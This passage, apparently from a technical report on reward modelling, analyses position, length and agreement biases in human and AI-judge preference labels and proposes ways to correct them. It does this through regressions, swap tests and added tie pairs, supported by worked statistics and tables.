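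Part of this rise is automatic, because the rules remove disagreement. They keep any slot preference that the annotators share, and can strengthen it. Suppose three annotators see two equally good responses in the same order, each has b = 0.4, and all use only the "slightly better" options. The pair survives only if all three agree, which happens 28% of the time. The favoured slot wins 77% of the surviving pairs, compared with 60% of individual choices, because requiring unanimity triples its log-odds. If four annotators judged the pair, two in each order, b would cancel and unanimous choices would have log-odds of 4d.

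A tie option doesn't make the remaining weak preferences reliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gave people an "about the same" option and asked ten of them to repeat their judgments after three days. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response, and ten people is a small sample. The paper used only the stronger preferences to test its models. This avoids the less stable labels but, like the consistency filter, leaves out the closest comparisons.

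People sometimes have no preference to report. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, and judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them. A forced choice in such a case would record a preference anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues caution that researchers have not yet shown whether filtering out inconsistent responses improves reward models.

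The safest way to collect comparisons is probably to use a graded scale with an explicit tie option and keep all the raw answers. Developers can later drop ties or merge the grades, but they can't recover a tie from a forced choice. They can test whether the tie option reduces the slot effect by offering it to a random half of the annotators.

### The cost of a second order

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the labelling. For the same money, developers could collect twice as many pairs, each judged once, with the order randomized and balanced across pairs. If they fit an order term, judging a new pair provides about as much statistical information as judging an old one again, and it also exposes the reward model to new text. Judging both orders is more valuable when developers plan to use a standard loss without an order term, because it balances every pair exactly.

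Flipping a subsample is much cheaper, but it measures the position effect without removing it. Watts and colleagues added flipped copies of 10% of their pairs. The human annotators and the AI judge each gave the same verdict in both orders for over 90% of these pairs on average. This is reassuring for their comparison of models, but those models varied widely in quality, and large quality gaps can hide a strong slot preference. In the table above, even an annotator with b = 2.2 is consistent on 86% of pairs with a gap of 4.

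Measuring the position effect in the subsample does not correct the other 90% of labels. Developers can use the measured effect to correct them only if they recorded the position of each response. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% of items as a low-cost check on stability. Swapping the order of the responses in half of those repeats would also show how much of the inconsistency comes from position.

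### AI annotators

Extra judgments from an AI judge cost little, so developers often request both orders. They should make the two requests separately, so that the first verdict isn't part of the input for the second, and store both verdicts. They should also store any probabilities the judge provides, because averaging log-odds can avoid attenuation.

Research from 2025 and 2026 uses several of the methods above. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) randomizes the order independently for every call to the judge. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) requires the judge to choose a winner in each order and records a tie if the choices conflict. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which trains judges for tasks that combine images and text, builds pairs in which one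 response should be better and keeps only those that the judge gets right in both orders. This is stricter than a consistency filter because it also removes consistent mistakes, but a judge that guessed at random in each order would still pass a quarter of the time. The largest developers may handle order differently from these papers.

The choice of method matters more for some judges than for others. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates position effects of about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5 on a summarization dataset. If these values add to the log-odds as b does here, averaging would barely change small gaps for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but would shrink them by about two thirds for Claude-Haiku-4.5.

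A tie option may also help less with AI judges than with people. In Watts and colleagues' study, the AI judge declared fewer ties than the human annotators. When humans had marked both responses as containing invented information, the AI judge still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for humans. Having the judge compare each pair in both orders and checking for conflicting verdicts at least provides evidence of close calls that it doesn't report as ties.

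### Who labels the responses

Balancing the order of responses does not affect a bias towards agreeing with the user, but the choice of annotators might. Shapira and colleagues distinguish two reasons annotators could reward agreement with a false belief. They may find an agreeing response more supportive even if they know the belief is false, or they may hold the belief themselves.

If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person is the most likely to hold the belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that this "author-coupled" labelling produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than labelling by independent annotators.

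Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing response 62% of the time, and others choose it 27% of the time. If the prompt writers all hold the belief and label their own prompts, the fitted gap is about 0.5 in favour of agreement. If independent annotators label the prompts instead and one in five of them holds the belief, agreement wins 34% of comparisons and the gap is about 0.66 in favour of correction. Independent annotators would help much less if most people shared the misconception, or if annotators mainly rewarded a supportive tone.

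Independent annotators, however, may not know what the author wanted, so they are less able to judge whether a response solved the original problem. Replacing authors everywhere could therefore make the labels less accurate in other respects. Developers could test the conjecture by having the author and an independent annotator judge the same pairs, each containing one response that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it. Even without such a test, developers should record whether the annotator wrote the prompt.

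## Measuring bias in the labels

Developers can measure a position effect from the labels alone if they recorded the order in which annotators saw the responses. To measure a preference for length or for agreement with the user, they also need a separate measure of quality.

### Slot win rates and swap tests

The simplest statistic is the slot win rate, the share of non-tied comparisons that the first response wins. If the order was random, an annotator with no position preference should produce a rate close to 50%. Without random ordering, a different rate may only mean that better responses appeared in one slot more often.

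Even with random order, the slot win rate understates the position effect when responses differ in quality. With b = 0.4, the first slot wins 60% of comparisons between equally good responses. If one response in each pair is better by 2, the first slot wins only 54%, because quality decides most of the comparisons. The same annotators can therefore produce different slot win rates on two datasets with different quality gaps.

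A swap test shows the same two responses in both orders, so the two slots hold equally good responses overall. If ties aren't allowed, the annotator can choose the first slot twice, the second slot twice, or the same response twice. The table gives the probability of each outcome if the two choices are independent.

| Annotator and pair | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Same response twice |
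|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, equally good responses | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| b = 0, true gap 0.5 | 23.5% | 23.5% | 53% |
| b = 0.4, true gap 0.5 | 34% | 15% | 51% |
| b = 2.2, true gap 0.5 | 79% | 1% | 20% |

An annotator with no position preference still switches responses on 47% of pairs with a gap of 0.5. A position effect of 0.4 raises this only to 49%. At moderate values of b, then, the share of inconsistent verdicts mostly measures how random the annotator's choices are. The position effect shows up in the imbalance between the first two columns. Dividing one probability by the other gives

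P(first slot twice) / P(second slot twice) = e^(d + b) · e^(b − d) = e^(2b),

so b is half the natural logarithm of this ratio. In the third row, half of ln(33.8/15.2) is 0.4. The score gap d cancels, which means that developers can pool pairs with different gaps.

This estimate, like the consistency filter's exact doubling, relies on the two choices being independent. If an annotator with a positive b has the same random error in both orders, the second slot never wins twice, and the estimate becomes infinite.

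### Estimating the position effect

The earlier method of taking half the sum and half the difference of two log-odds doesn't need repeated judgments of the same pair. If A wins 711 of 1,000 comparisons when it comes first and 525 of 1,000 when it comes second, the log-odds are 0.9 and 0.1, which give d = 0.5 and b = 0.4. The standard error of b is about 0.05, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.3 to 0.5. Both estimates are too small if the gaps vary widely within each set of 1,000 comparisons, because the calculation uses a single gap for every pair.

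Real datasets contain many models and prompts, so developers usually estimate all the parameters together. If each record includes the display order, they can fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the annotator chose the first response from the differences between the two responses. The constant in this regression is b.

Davidson and Beaver's order term from 1977 does the same job in the language of strengths. Write v for a response's strength, which is e raised to the power of its score. *LLMAdBench* combines the order term with an allowance for ties, so that the probability of choosing the first response is

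v₁eᵇ / (v₁eᵇ + v₂ + ν√(v₁v₂eᵇ)).

ν measures how readily the annotator declares a tie. The probability that the second response wins has the same denominator, with v₂ as its numerator, and the probability of a tie has the last term of the denominator as its numerator. Among decided comparisons, the odds in favour of the first response are v₁eᵇ/v₂, whatever the value of ν. Their logarithm is d + b, so b means the same as it did without ties. Under this model, ties are most likely when the effect of the slot offsets the difference in quality, so that d + b = 0.

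A small position effect takes many comparisons to detect. Developers need about 1,800 decided pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a slot win rate of 53.3% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 200 for a rate of 60%.

These numbers hold only if choices are independent, but one annotator's choices tend to resemble each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk correct for this in the standard way, dividing the sample size by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of choices each annotator makes and ρ is the correlation among them. If each annotator judges 20 pairs and ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, and detecting the 53.3% rate takes about 3,500 pairs.

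### Position effects in people

Human data suggest small position effects, but few studies separate them cleanly from response quality. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, so the second won 53.3% of the tasks where they preferred one. With more than 7,000 such tasks, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models in the second position could explain it.

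If position explained the whole imbalance and the responses were equally good, b would be about −0.13, which would shrink score gaps by less than 1% in balanced order. The true effect could be larger, because quality differences hide part of a position effect. If the responses' scores typically differed by 2, an effect of about −0.3 would produce the same slot win rate and shrink small gaps by about 2%. The effect could also be smaller, because each result combines the judgments of about three people, which can magnify a preference they share. Neither adjustment suggests that position shrank this dataset's score gaps much.

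In PARIKSHA, Watts and colleagues found that neither response position won noticeably more often overall. Human verdicts were more than 90% consistent across nearly 2,000 swapped pairs. But each verdict was the majority of three votes, which makes verdicts more consistent than individual choices. If each person independently picks the better response 80% of the time, one person's two choices match on 68% of pairs, while two majority verdicts match on 81%. The result is therefore better evidence about aggregated labels than about single annotators.

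*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows why a swap test needs a baseline. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared 750 pairs of answers. The paper reports an order bias of 20%, meaning that workers chose one particular slot in both orders on 20% of pairs. Someone choosing at random would do so 25% of the time. The paper gives only the higher of the two slot rates, which isn't enough to calculate b. It would be zero if workers also chose the other slot in both orders on 20% of pairs, but about 0.7 in size if they did so on 5%.

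*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) leaves the same ambiguity as HelpSteer2-Preference. It collected human judgments of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. On every criterion except safety, annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of decided judgments. The excess over 50% would be a substantial position effect if the models had been equally likely to supply response A. But if better models supplied it more often, some or all of the excess would reflect quality. One person judged each pair, with a later review, so the human labels contain no swap test that could distinguish position bias from quality.

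### Position effects in AI judges

Before 2025, the size and direction of the effect varied widely between judges. Lee and colleagues, who trained reward models on AI labels, tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2. The largest chose the same slot in both orders for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. Random choices would give 50%, so we can't tell from the smallest model's figure alone how much of its inconsistency came from a slot preference.

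Koo and colleagues measured bias toward each slot separately. GPT-4 chose the first slot in both orders on 17% of pairs and the second in both orders on 6%. Falcon, a model with 40 billion parameters, chose the first in both orders on 74%. Two smaller models, Alpaca and Baize, chose the second in both orders on 82% and 95%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that not all judges prefer the response they read first.

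The same is true of more recent judges. *LLMAdBench* tested eight of them on pairs of chatbot responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. It estimated each judge's position effect with the order term and also swapped the order of the responses in every pair. The table shows the results for overall preference when a label marked the advertisement as sponsored.

| Judge | First slot's share of decided choices | Estimated b | Verdicts that changed after swapping |
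|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 37% | −0.87 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36% | −0.80 | 40% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 42% | −0.59 | 24% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 39% | −0.58 | 33% |
| Grok-4.1 | 47% | −0.19 | 18% |
| Kimi-K3 | 47% | −0.19 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | −0.04 | 13% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 54% | +0.24 | 32% |

Six of the eight models favoured the second slot, whether or not the advertisement carried a label. GPT-5.4's estimate was compatible with zero in both conditions. Only Llama-4-Maverick favoured the first slot.

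The slot win rate understates the size of b. For example, Gemini-3.1-Pro's slot win rate of 37% corresponds to log-odds of −0.52, but the estimate of b is −0.87 once the fitted model accounts for the judge's preferences about where the advertisement goes. With an effect this strong, averaging the two orders would shrink small score gaps by about 17%.

Llama-4-Maverick changed about as many verdicts as Mistral-Large-3, though its estimated effect was less than half as large. Some of the changes must therefore have another cause, such as random variation or slot preferences that differ between prompts and cancel out when averaged.

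Ties also complicate the comparison. *LLMAdBench* counts a verdict as changed if it goes from a tie to a choice, or the reverse. When judging which response left the answer more useful, Gemini-3.1-Pro declared a tie on 91% of unlabelled pairs and changed 12% of its verdicts. When judging which response read more naturally, it declared a tie on 2% and changed 35%. The 12% doesn't show that the judge had no difficulty with order, because it rarely chose either response.

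Mikhailov and colleagues ran a swap test on twelve LLM judges, most of them older, and found that they favored the first slot on average. The judges chose the first slot in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders on 4.2%. Small models account for much of this difference. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first slot twice on 46% of comparisons, and LLaMA-3.1-8B on 34%. GPT-5 favored the second slot, choosing it twice on 6.1% of comparisons and the first slot twice on 1.0%. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4 showed almost no preference overall.

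A judge with little overall preference for either slot can still change its verdict when the responses are swapped. Qwen3-32B chose the first slot in both orders on 4.9% of comparisons and the second slot in both on 5.7%, but it kept its verdict on only 68%. Most of the changes must have involved a tie in one order. These figures cover only comparisons in which the judge gave a readable verdict in both orders, which excludes nearly half of Phi-4-mini's.

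The position effect also varied with the criterion and the language in Mikhailov and colleagues' data. It was strongest when judges assessed relevance and weakest when they assessed naturalness. It was more than twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French, although the English set used additional prompts and different response models. A value of b measured on one kind of prompt may therefore not hold for another.

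Reporting only an average over both orders hides position bias. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports how often AI judges agreed with human preferences, averaged over both orders to offset this bias. On a harmlessness dataset, an early version of GPT-4 agreed with people 56% of the time when it compared two responses, and 79% when it scored each response separately. A strong preference for one position would pull the comparison figure towards 50%, but so would poor judgment of harmful content. The agreement rate for each order would help to distinguish these explanations.

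Human labels on randomly ordered pairs offer another check for position bias. *LLMAdBench* used such labels to test Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On pairs with a labelled advertisement, the model agreed with annotators 78% of the time when they preferred the second response, but only 20% of the time when they preferred the first. After preference training on human comparisons, each included in both orders, the figures were 67% and 49%. The remaining gap may partly reflect the annotators' own position bias, since the test treats their labels as correct.

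### Regressing choices on length and format

Because swapping doesn't reveal a text-linked bias, developers can instead extend the logistic regression that gives b:

log-odds that the first response wins = b + w_quality Δq + w_length ΔL + w_format Δf.

Each Δ is the first response's value minus the second's. Quality might come from expert ratings or automatic tests, length from a word count, and format from a count of headings or bullet points. The weight w_length estimates how much annotators favour a longer response of equal quality and similar format. Including b matters if the order of the responses was not balanced, because longer responses may have come first more often.

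The form of the length variable can change the result. Watts and colleagues found that the longer response's advantage grew with the difference in length, then fell when the difference exceeded 100 words. They suggest that very long responses may have contained gibberish. A regression that gives every additional word the same weight would average over the rise and fall. Grouping pairs by the difference or ratio of their lengths would reveal this pattern.

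The weight also depends on how accurately quality is measured. Suppose annotators care about quality, with a weight of 1, and not at all about length. Better responses tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5 between the differences in quality and length. If the quality ratings contain random error, they leave some real differences in quality unexplained, and the fitted weight on length includes some of their effect. The table gives the fitted weights when score gaps are small and both differences have a standard deviation of 1.

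| Share of the ratings' variance that reflects true quality | Fitted weight on quality | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.29 |

With ratings of middling reliability, the regression reports a length bias in annotators who have none, however many comparisons it uses.

Errors in the ratings can also hide a real bias. Suppose annotators add 0.3 for each unit of length, and the people who rated quality also gave 0.3 of a point too much for each unit. Controlling for their ratings then removes the whole effect. In general, the fitted weight is

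w_length − w_quality × c,

where c is the excess credit that the ratings give to length. Here it is 0.3 − 1 × 0.3 = 0. The regression finds no length bias because the choices and the control share it.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated each of two responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing between them. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the final preference. The helpfulness ratings would be a convenient control for quality, but they would probably contain many of the same biases as the choices.

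A developer can reduce the first problem by collecting two independent quality ratings, because their correlation indicates how much random error they contain. The correlation does not reveal a bias that both raters share. Checking facts or running code is less prone to such a bias, but it misses qualities such as clarity. A cautious analyst would fit the regression separately with each of several quality measures and report the range of the length weights. If the sign of the weight depends on the measure, the data don't establish a bias in either direction.

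Changing one property of a text while holding the rest fixed avoids most of this difficulty. *LLMAdBench* varied where an advertisement appeared in a response and kept the answer, the advertised product and the core message the same, with small wording changes to make the advertisement fit. When a label marked the advertisement as sponsored, people liked it best at the end. Without a label, they preferred it late in the response but before the end. Seven of the eight AI judges favoured the end in both cases, and the eighth did so only when there was a label.

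Better answers at one position cannot explain the judges' preference, because the answers were otherwise the same. The comparison also doesn't rely on quality ratings, but it still uses human preferences as the standard. Those preferences came from 12 students and researchers, and a different group might have set a different standard.

### How often people and judges choose the longer response

Recent figures show that many AI judges favour longer responses more than people do, though the figures don't isolate length bias from other influences. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, AI judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges chose it more often than people did on the same comparisons.

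The human rate is a rough control for quality. If people preferred longer responses only because they were better, the judges' excess of 4.7 points would estimate the judges' bias toward length. If people also favoured length for its own sake, the excess would understate that bias. The excess may also reflect something that varies with length, such as extra detail that judges value and people don't.

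The excess was concentrated in pairs with a large difference in length. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer response about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one response was at least twice as long, judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. The average excess was 6.5 points for naturalness and 1.4 for relevance, so length bias can't be summarized well by a single number.

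Earlier studies are less consistent. Watts and colleagues found in 2024 that a GPT-4 judge chose the longer response about 60% of the time when the difference was 40 to 100 words, and that people favoured length slightly more. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that people favoured length more than model judges did in Hindi, where annotators were especially likely to prefer longer responses, but the difference largely disappeared when they excluded three judges that often gave unreadable verdicts. Koo and colleagues found almost no length preference in crowdworkers, who chose the longer answer 52% of the time, while ChatGPT chose it 63% of the time. The studies used different responses, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in how often the longer one was better.

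Judges can also favour a style that resembles their own. Mikhailov and colleagues compared how often judges chose responses from their own model family with how often people and unrelated judges did. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and source model, the judge favoured the model from its own family by 5 to 11 points. But GPT-4o-mini, which favoured its own responses by 10 points, chose GPT-4's 7 points less often than expected from the comparison.

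A judge's preference for its own model family is text-linked, because the judge sees no model names and must be responding to something in the wording. A developer can detect this preference by adding the source model to the regression, provided that the judge compares its own family with several others and that the quality measure comes from a source other than the judge.

### Measuring agreement with the user

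Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. How much of this association is bias depends on how often the user was right, since agreeing with a correct user is usually part of a good answer.

A regression cannot separate agreement from accuracy if every prompt contains a false belief. The agreeing response is then always the inaccurate one, so the data determine only the difference between the two weights. Adding prompts in which the user states a true belief solves the problem, because agreement and accuracy then point the same way. For a pair with one agreeing and one disagreeing response, the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing one are

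- w_agree − w_accuracy when the belief is false
- w_agree + w_accuracy when the belief is true.

Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 38% of the time when the user's belief is false and 82% of the time when it is true. The log-odds are −0.5 and 1.5. Half their sum gives w_agree = 0.5, and half their difference gives w_accuracy = 1.0. The positive w_agree shows that these annotators are biased towards agreement, even though they usually correct a mistaken user. Counting only their choices on false beliefs would miss this bias.

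The calculation assumes that accuracy matters equally in both sets of prompts and that annotators can tell which response is accurate. An annotator who shares the user's false belief may be trying to reward accuracy by choosing the agreeing response, but the choice will count towards w_agree. Developers could ask annotators for their own answer before showing them the responses, then estimate the weights separately for those who knew the truth. The combined weight determines the effect on the reward model, because shared false beliefs and a preference for agreement both make the agreeing response more likely to win. Separating the two would help developers decide whether to recruit better-informed annotators or change the instructions.

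### Why agreement between annotators isn't enough

Developers often check labels by measuring how often annotators agree. High agreement shows that the labels are reproducible, but it can come from a shared bias. Suppose two annotators each add 3 to the log-odds of choosing the longer response. When the responses are equally good, each annotator chooses the longer one 95% of the time, and the two agree on 91% of pairs, compared with 50% without the bias.

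Cohen's κ, a common statistic, corrects for the agreement expected by chance from the annotators' overall label frequencies. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If the longer response appears equally often in each slot, each annotator uses the labels "first" and "second" equally often, so chance agreement is 50%. κ is then 0.82, which would count as excellent by the usual standards.

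A shared slot preference affects κ differently. If the annotators instead add 3 to the first slot and see the responses in the same order, they again agree on 91% of pairs. But because both label almost everything "first", chance agreement is also 91%, and κ is zero. A low κ can therefore suggest a shared slot preference in this simple case, but a high κ does not rule out a shared preference for length.

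AI judges appear to share errors. The five judges that best predicted human preferences in Mikhailov and colleagues' study had an average κ of 0.46 with each other, but only 0.28 with people. When one of the five disagreed with the human label, another also disagreed with it 69% of the time, against a base rate of 38%. All five gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons. In more than half of these, they chose a winner where the human annotator had seen a tie.

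These "errors" are disagreements with a single annotator's reviewed label, and some of those labels may be wrong. But pooling judges also did little to help in a second benchmark, *LLMAdBench*. A majority vote of all eight judges matched human labels 47.9% of the time when the advertisement had a label, compared with 48.1% for the best single judge. For unlabelled advertisements, the figures were 50.4% and 50.3%. If the judges' errors had been largely independent, the vote should have been clearly better than the best single judge.

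Reliability tests on people have the same limitation. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its source conversations in half and estimated human placement preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.97 or higher for overall preference, after a correction for sample size. This shows that the averages are stable for these 12 annotators, but a taste they all shared would be equally stable.

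### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stressful working conditions might cause some of the biases annotators share. They expect the largest effect in emotional conversations, where annotators under strain might favour responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them strongly and delay practical advice. Their proposal includes no preference data to test this, and most public evidence about strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot responses.

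If many annotators work for the same company and see similar material, their preferences could be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. By the correction given earlier, these annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the average preference less certain, but it neither creates nor removes a shift in that average.

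To test this hypothesis, researchers would need timestamps and annotator identifiers to see whether choices drift during a working session, and a history of assigned prompts to see whether choices change after distressing material. Most public datasets lack these records. Researchers would also have to control for changes in prompt topic, instructions and the models that wrote the responses, any of which could produce the same drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that stable preferences after such controls would weaken the hypothesis. Drift after exposure would strengthen it, but showing that exposure caused the drift would also require separating exposure from the other conditions that changed with it.

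## Choosing and adding training pairs to weaken an unwanted correlation

Developers can weaken the effect of annotators' preference for longer responses, or for responses that agree with the user, by discarding, adding or reweighting training pairs until the unwanted property no longer predicts which response won. Balancing the order in which annotators see the responses doesn't remove these preferences.

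### Balancing wins by length

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count by Singhal and others that found the longer response was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. The simplest remedy is to randomly discard pairs in which the longer response won until longer and shorter responses win equally often.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the longer response won 620. Discarding 240 of those wins leaves 380 on each side, so a model whose only feature is length fits a weight of zero. Discarding them multiplies the odds that the longer response wins by 380/620 in every pair, which subtracts 0.49 from the log-odds. This is the right correction if the annotators' length bias was 0.49. If longer responses won because they were better, it penalizes length by 0.49, and a longer response that is better by 0.49 gets the same score as the shorter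 one.

Keeping only pairs of nearly equal length avoids this overcorrection, but it makes the length terms in the feature-matching condition close to zero, so the fit hardly constrains the weight on length. The reward for a much longer response then depends on how the network happens to generalise. To teach a reward model that length doesn't matter, developers need pairs that differ in length but not in quality.

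### Training on ties

Such a pair is a tie. Moya and colleagues add ties to the ordinary training data and pick the "winner" of each by a coin flip, so the standard loss needs no change. Entering each tie twice, once with each response as the winner, has the same effect on average. (Flipping the order of a pair is different, because it moves the responses but keeps the winner.)

If z is the score gap between the two responses, the average loss on a tie is

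−½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z) = log(2 cosh(z/2)) ≈ log 2 + z²/8.

The first step uses σ(z)σ(−z) = 1/(4 cosh²(z/2)), and the approximation holds when the gap z is small. The loss is lowest at z = 0, where it is 0.69, and rises to 0.81 at a gap of 1 and 1.13 at a gap of 2. Its slope, ½ tanh(z/2), is about z/4 for small gaps and never exceeds ½, which limits how strongly any single tie can pull the gap toward zero.

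With a linear reward, z = w·Δφ, and the ties penalize the squared weight of every feature that differs between the tied responses. Unlike weight decay, they don't penalize the weight of a feature that has the same value in both responses.

The 1,000 pairs in the earlier example gave length a fitted weight of 0.49. Adding 1,000 ties with the same length difference gives the longer response 620 + 500 wins out of 2,000, or 56%, and the weight falls to 0.24. With 3,000 ties, it falls to 0.12. If the length difference in the ties is twice as large, 1,000 ties lower the weight to about 0.10, because the penalty grows with the square of the difference. The weight on correctness, which comes from separate pairs that differ only in correctness, stays at 0.99, whereas weight decay had cut it to 0.68.

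Ties also help when quality and length are correlated. In the small-gap formula for one causal and one spurious feature, they add one term to the denominator:

w_length = 2 (m_length − ρ · m_quality) / (1 − ρ² + k).

As before, m is the winners' average lead on a feature and ρ is the association between the two features. The new term k is the number of ties per ordinary pair multiplied by the mean squared length difference in the ties. The table uses m = 0.2 for both features and ρ = 0.5.

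| k | Fitted weight on quality | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no ties) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The weight on quality rises towards 0.40, its value in a model with no length feature. Moya and colleagues call this "decontamination". In a simulation with five causal and five spurious features, ties moved the causal weights about 80% of the way to the values fitted without the spurious features.

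If annotators favour length, adding ties to remove the weight on length raises the quality weight partly because quality is correlated with length, so part of the increase reflects their preference for length. Suppose thoroughness tends to make responses longer and accuracy does not. The ties would then raise the weight on thoroughness but not on accuracy, and the policy would still be somewhat wordier than if it had been trained on unbiased labels.

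### What the theorem requires

Like the earlier theorem on spurious weight, the formal result assumes linear rewards and small score gaps. It also assumes that the two responses in a tie have identical causal features but different spurious ones, and that the winner is random. Finally, it needs a stability condition, which is that mixing in ties must not strengthen the ordinary pairs' overall push towards spurious weight. The formula above implies that this condition always holds with one causal and one spurious feature, but a badly chosen set of ties could violate it when there are many features.

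Under these conditions, Moya and colleagues prove that adding ties does not increase spurious features' contribution to the spread of score gaps on ordinary pairs. If there is a single spurious feature, adding ties also does not increase the harm from a change in its correlation with quality at deployment, to a first approximation. The guarantee is weaker for several spurious features: the harm stays within the worst case for a shift of that size without ties, but a particular shift could still do more harm than it would have without them.

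A simpler bound applies when the spurious features are uncorrelated with each other and equally variable. If ties make up a share s of the data, and their spurious differences have τ times the mean square of those in ordinary pairs, the spurious weights shrink to at most

(1 − s) / (1 − s + sτ)

of their former size. With τ = 5, that is 64% for one tie in ten, 32% for three in ten and 17% for half. In a simulation with 8,000 training examples, the measured weights followed this curve.

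### Results beyond linear models

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, so the evidence there is experimental. Moya and colleagues trained a small network on ordinary pairs, and it chose the better response only about 25% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the worse one. When ties made up a quarter of the data, this rose to about 70%, with no loss of accuracy on pairs like those in training. The network still depended substantially on the shortcut. Its accuracy was about 45 points higher when the shortcut agreed with quality than when it conflicted, compared with 70 points higher without ties. With few training pairs, ties made little visible difference because ordinary estimation error dominated.

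For the hotel task, each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality. One coin flip decided which hotel got the best values of the irrelevant attributes and which got the worst, and a second chose the winner. A comparison version used near-equal pairs whose irrelevant attributes still followed the small difference in quality. Ties were 30% of the training data in both versions.

| Training data | Accuracy with the training correlation | With no correlation | With the correlation reversed |
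|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ties with attributes that follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Ties with strong random contrasts | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Strong contrasts help, as the squared penalty predicts. But the last model is least accurate when the attributes carry no information, whereas a model that had simply stopped using them should score about the same in all three columns. The last model may still use the attributes in some less direct way.

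Accuracy under the reversed correlation rose with the share of ties in the data, and about half of the gain came from the first tenth. Over five training runs at each setting, accuracy averaged 64.1% without ties, about 75.5% when ties were a tenth of the data, and 86.4% when they were half.

### Selecting ties under a budget

If good ties are expensive to make or slow to train on, developers will want the most useful ones. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the slope of the tie loss, which is zero when the model already gives both responses the same score. Suppose a model overrates both length and emojis. It may score a long plain response and a short one full of emojis almost equally because the two errors cancel, so training on them as a tie would change almost nothing.

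They measure reliance on spurious features by E, the average squared contribution of those features to the score gap. The influence of a tie is the rate at which E falls as the tie gains weight in training. Up to a constant, it is

∇E · H⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of the tie loss and H is the curvature of the loss on the ordinary pairs. The gradient gives the direction of the tie's push, and H⁻¹ accounts for how the other weights readjust. Because of that readjustment, some ties have negative influence and make the bias slightly worse. For small tie weights the influences add up, so the best set of a given size is the one with the highest individual influences.

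Computing influence for a language model requires gradients for every candidate and an estimate of the curvature. Choosing the ties with the largest score gaps in either direction takes less computation, because it requires only scoring the responses. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that this rule is the best on average among rules that use only the gaps, if the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in ordinary pairs. A tie with score gap z then has an expected influence proportional to |z| tanh(|z|/2), which increases with |z|.

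The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs alone.
2. Copy the winner of some of those pairs and change only the unwanted attributes, so that the original and the copy form a tie.
3. Score both versions with the trained model and keep the ties with the largest gaps.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was a new version of the hotel comparison. The other compared a safe and an unsafe response to the same request. The safe response always won, and it usually contained more blue diamond emojis. They made each tie by deleting the emojis from the safe response.

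| Ties added | Hotels, attributes reversed | Hotels, attributes uninformative | Emojis uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
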